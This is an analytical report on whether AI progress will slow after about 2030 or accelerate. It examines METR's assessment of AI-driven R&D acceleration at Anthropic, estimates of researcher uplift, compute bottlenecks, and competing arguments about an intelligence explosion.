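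The share of the world's chips that leading AI companies can use is also limited. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, they will need all of it by about the middle of 2029. Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

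Many forecasters conclude that the yearly chance of reaching superhuman AI is highest before about 2030. Their reasoning resembles Cotra's. Nobody knows how much effective compute superhuman AI requires, so forecasters spread the probability over many powers of ten. The chance in a given year then depends on how much of that range AI developers cover that year.

Suppose each further tenfold increase in effective compute has an 8% chance of being enough. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 12.5-fold, and the yearly chance is about 9%. If spending on training then stops growing, compute grows only as chips improve, by 1.49-fold a year, and the chance falls to under 5%. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5-fold a year because researchers can't increase their experiments as quickly, the chance falls to about 3%.

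Nesov estimates that the largest training runs will grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, or almost fourfold a year, then 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, or just over twofold a year. He expects models to improve less over those three years than over the previous two.

Growth in computing power could slow gradually, because companies keep adding chips even when their spending is flat. Suppose the world's stock triples in a year from 10 million to 30 million H100-equivalents and spending then stops growing. The same spending would buy almost 30 million more the next year because chips have improved, doubling the stock. The year after, the stock would grow by about 74%. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029. Companies also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI reports that in the year to autumn 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while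 raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Some forecasters doubt that the slowdown will come so soon, because AI might raise economic output quickly enough to make spending that looks impossible today affordable. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker expects economists to call a forecast of 10% yearly growth by 2035 insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low. But AI would have to transform the economy by about 2030 for the money to arrive before the old trend ends. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that it will.

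The argument also depends on the assumption that AI improves mainly when compute grows. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is a missing idea could reply that finding it depends on how many experiments researchers can run each year. They will be able to run far more in 2032 than in 2027, even if the number is no longer growing quickly, so on this view the chance of finding the idea in a given year need not fall. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI. If AI takes over improving that software before the early 2030s, progress could continue after growth in chips and spending has slowed.

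## Will AI that does AI research make progress faster still?

Anthropic's records are the best evidence of how much of the work of improving AI is already done by AI. METR's study of these records led several forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. It is less clear whether the study also gives reason to expect an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

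### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Its staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though those companies give it free use of their models.

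Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimates:

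| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got the wider range by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later growth look more dramatic.

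METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.4 may be more accurate than 1.9.

Unreleased models are the best reason to think that the faster pace will last. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

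METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic employees disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers had seen "signs of life".

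Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Readers can argue about the benchmark trend but have to trust METR's judgement on what caused it.

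Anthropic's private estimates were similar to METR's. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version had a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, but both estimates depend on records that only Anthropic can release.

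### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra works out this labour uplift, the number of times faster AI makes the human work in research, from the inputs to AI progress. An uplift of 10 means that researchers with AI achieve as much as they would without it if they could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would get in one another's way.

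Cotra's calculation separates algorithms from training compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace (⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2). She uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

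Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, and the simplest common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a measures how much labour matters relative to experiment compute. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, which makes a about 0.5, so doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by only about 1.4 (√2). Labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes a four- to ninefold uplift in labour.

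That would be enough at the start of the acceleration, but faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift needed by autumn 2026 was about 10, though she considers this very uncertain.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 but considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The uplifts below come from Redwood's formula and leave out Cotra's extra allowance for harder ideas.

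| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Uplift if a = 0.7 | Uplift if a = 0.55 | Uplift if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 times | 2.8 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |

The middle row matches METR's main estimate if AI caused 80% of the extra speed. On the same assumption, the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives a result close to the top row. An uplift of 2 would mean AI is a very good assistant, while an uplift of 11 would mean it already does most of the work.

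When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4x, which implies that roughly 40x would be needed. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this estimate and thought about 5x would be enough.

In the same essay, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the actual uplift from Mythos Preview was only about 1.55. With an exponent of 0.55, this gives an overall speed-up of about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR's estimate therefore surprised even someone who had studied the question closely. Either uplift more than doubled between spring and October, or something besides labour contributed to the speed-up.

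### What staff reports are worth

In October, Anthropic employees said in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. They answered with emoji reactions. The result is close to Cotra's estimate of 10 times, but METR treated it as "very loose evidence".

METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people judge AI's help. AI slowed the programmers down, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The emoji polls, a separate exercise, were even less formal.

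Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple also inflates the answer. Someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent 1,100% increase. People may also answer with their best days in mind. With AI, Tadepalli took eight hours to write a review of METR's findings that would otherwise have taken him a working week. That is a fivefold gain, but he does not work that much faster on everything.

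A better test is to ask what people would give up to keep their AI. Tadepalli calculates that if uplift were 7, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its compute for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, than stop using frontier AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's method, that implies an uplift of about 1.3.

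However, GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the total uplift over working without AI must be larger. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. The answers are good evidence against an uplift of 12 at OpenAI, but they are consistent with 2 or 3.

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate the productivity uplift from AI without relying on self-reports. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

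Kwa's estimate of the uplift barely changes with how well coding and other research work substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 3.1. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code. If they are good substitutes, researchers would now spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour would be only about four times as productive.

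Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, though the estimate was very imprecise. Dividing by 1.8 would leave a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of about 2. Researchers also now ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that any help AI gives with other work would raise the total.

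METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI. This avoided the problem that spoiled the previous trial, where people were reluctant to work without it. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

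This is the gain over Opus 4.6, so the total gain from AI is this number multiplied by Opus 4.6's own contribution. If that contribution was 1.5, the total would be 2.7. But AI helps most with tasks like this one, because a program's running time is easy to measure and quick to test.

These methods suggest an uplift closer to 2 or 3 than to 12. They mostly describe conditions before October or at other companies, so they do not rule out a higher uplift at Anthropic by then. But with an exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast, which leaves much of METR's main estimate unexplained.

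### Did extra computing power do part of the work?

Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. In Redwood Research's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend multiplies overall progress by 1.24, even if AI gives researchers no additional help.

Together, the two explanations almost exactly match METR's main estimate. An uplift of 2.5 and twice the usual experiment compute would make overall progress about 1.84 times as fast. With that much compute, doubling the overall pace would require an uplift of about 3 instead of 5.3. The surprising acceleration could therefore have happened without an uplift as large as staff reported.

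Tadepalli does not have figures for Anthropic's experiment compute. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips, because each chip now yields more. The argument is good, but Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, and the increase in experiment compute could have been much less than a doubling.

The extra compute could also count as part of AI's contribution, if Anthropic added it only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing. That would be consistent with METR's guess of 80%. The role of compute would still matter for forecasts, because a company that has already moved a large share of its chips to research cannot keep doing so. Speed gained this way would level off unless the total supply of chips also grew faster.

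Tadepalli's other evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In the spring of 2026 its public models were far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but by November its Gemini 4 models led on some benchmarks. Google's data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If better internal AI were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

This shows that a company can still catch up, but it is weaker evidence of how much AI helps, because DeepMind has its own internal models and an enormous supply of chips, and companies release their models at different times. Anthropic could also be pulling ahead with unreleased models. The best evidence of its acceleration comes from such models, so its public models are not enough to settle the question.

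### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model of AI progress gave a date of 2040, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he moves strongly towards the earlier dates but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

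He breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour. More labour increases the research effort, which also depends on computing power. More effort produces better AI. An intelligence explosion requires the whole loop to speed itself up even if computing power stays fixed.

Suppose an improvement that doubles effective compute also makes research labour four times as productive. With fixed computing power and an exponent of 0.55 on labour, total research effort rises to about 2.14 times its previous level. If the next doubling takes twice as much effort because ideas have become harder to find, it will arrive in 93% of the time the last one took (2 ÷ 2.14), and progress will speed up, at least for a while. If the next doubling takes three times as much effort, it will take 40% longer than the last one, and progress will slow down.

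The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. AI companies have dealt with this difficulty for years by hiring more people and buying more chips. METR (2026) describes a recent paper by nine economists, including two METR researchers, that uses a series of simple models to study how AI may accelerate AI research.

Davidson assesses what METR's findings show about each stage:

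| Stage | What METR's findings suggest | Davidson's revised view |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more labour | A moderate rise in ability greatly increased research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour raises total effort | Progress roughly doubled without a shortage of compute stopping it | Stronger, but compute could still become a bottleneck |
| More effort produces better AI | Some recent gains came easily, for example from reinforcement learning | Slightly stronger |

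These judgements depend on one another. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much of the extra labour still has to explain why progress became faster. Improvements may have become easier to find, in which case additional effort achieves more than it seemed to. Tadepalli suggests that extra compute for experiments could also explain it, since this would raise total effort even if none of the stages were stronger than people had thought.

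Davidson has a simpler reason for expecting earlier dates. AI is already better at research than he had realised, and it is improving faster. This reason holds even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. Without an explosion, he still expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is more than society can handle.

The difference matters to anyone using METR's findings to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson, who read the same findings, is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project and thinks the evidence could still support either view.

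### Compute as a later bottleneck

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough labour could make algorithms improve at any speed, however few experiments researchers could run. That cannot be true in practice, because even a perfect researcher sometimes has to wait for a result. Redwood Research trusts the formula only for increases of up to about 30 times.

A more flexible production function allows for this. It is called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, and with Redwood Research's weights it becomes:

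pace = [0.55 × labour^r + 0.45 × experiment compute^r]^(1/r)

The more negative r is, the harder it is to replace experiments with thought. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The values of r in the next table are only illustrative, and the table assumes that experiment compute follows its usual trend.

| Assumption | Uplift for algorithms to improve 2.05 times as fast | Uplift for 5 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up in algorithms |
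|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck (r close to 0) | 3.7 | 19 | unlimited |
| Mild bottleneck (r = −0.43) | 4.6 | about 250 | 6.4 times |
| Severe bottleneck (r = −1) | 15 | impossible | 2.2 times |

METR's main estimate corresponds to a 2.05-fold speed-up in algorithms. At that speed, an outsider could hardly tell a mild bottleneck from none, because the uplift needed is 4.6 with a mild bottleneck and 3.7 without one. A fivefold speed-up would require an uplift of about 250 with a mild bottleneck and 19 without one.

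For this reason, Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest bottleneck views, which he has seen some economists defend, but not a bottleneck that appears later. The findings would rule out the severe case in the table if the true uplift is 3 or 4. But if Anthropic's employees are right about 12, the severe case fits quite well, and algorithms at Anthropic would already be improving almost as fast as they could without more compute. The highest estimates of uplift are therefore not necessarily the strongest evidence for an explosion.

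Some improvements may also work only in very large models. If so, however quickly researchers worked, they would need ever larger training runs to find or benefit from them. The evidence against this is that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this one of METR's significant results. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a year is too short to show what would happen after full automation.

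### Naam's case against an explosion

In late September, six weeks before METR's findings appeared, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that even fully automated AI research would probably not set off an explosion. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

If the loop has only a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, an initial improvement of 10% leads to another of 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. At a tenth of the strength, the total is about 11%. In both cases AI would add something to its own progress, but each round would be smaller than the last. At the full strength needed, every round would be as large as the one before, and above that the rounds would grow.

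Naam's reasons include that ideas are getting harder to find and that companies need exponentially growing resources to maintain a steady pace. He also argues that impressive figures for AI use inside companies correspond to much smaller gains in progress. One example is the gap between Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and Kwa's uplift estimate of about 2.5. Like Cotra, he suggests that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress from slowing.

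He also found no sign of runaway acceleration in the data. METR's findings have weakened this argument because they cover models that nobody outside Anthropic could see in September. Progress at one leading company had probably sped up considerably by then.

They weaken his main claim less. Anthropic's models improved partly because the company trained them with more compute, and the better models then helped its researchers. AI's help could therefore keep growing even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. Measuring the loop would require knowing how much of the improvement in AI came from earlier AI and how much from more chips, which METR's doubling does not show.

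Naam thinks AI will improve incredibly quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His estimate is best read as an argument against a sudden jump to superintelligence. A SAR could still arrive fairly soon if he is right.

### Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful new figure would be Anthropic's monthly compute use for experiments since early 2025. If it stayed on trend, Tadepalli's explanation would fail and AI labour would have to account for most of the acceleration. If it doubled relative to trend, an uplift of about 2.5 would be enough to explain the acceleration.

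The pace of progress during 2027 would also be informative, provided someone tracks compute alongside it:

| What happens at Anthropic in 2027 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating while compute grows at its usual rate | The loop is speeding itself up |
| Progress stays at about twice the old rate | AI labour is growing just fast enough to offset harder ideas |
| Uplift rises sharply but algorithms improve no faster | Compute for experiments has become a bottleneck |
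| Progress returns to the old rate | Much of the acceleration came from gains that happen only once |

By Cotra's reasoning, a constant doubled pace of progress would mean that AI's contribution was still growing, because uplift has to keep rising to hold that pace if compute does not grow faster.

Comparing companies would help identify the cause. If OpenAI and Google sped up as much as Anthropic while automating less of their research, a shared cause such as a new training method would be more likely than AI labour. If progress sped up most at the companies that had automated the most research, that would support METR's guess.

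There are also better ways to measure uplift. METR could repeat its randomised comparison with each new model, on several tasks, including some where a single experiment takes days. Anthropic could ask its researchers how much compute or how many colleagues they would give up to keep their AI, as OpenAI did. Redwood Research would prefer an outside organisation to run such surveys and to question people who understand exactly what uplift means.

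Public contests provide evidence about AI research that companies can't redact. METR's *Notes* include an April 2026 analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The analysis separates the contributions of people from those of AI agents. If agents began to find most of the improvements and records fell faster, that would show AI speeding up algorithmic research. But training a small model takes little compute, so the contest can't show whether a shortage of compute is holding research back, or reveal methods that work only at large scale.

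Benchmark scores alone will become less useful because Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests in its index. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be more informative. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full findings and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for them.
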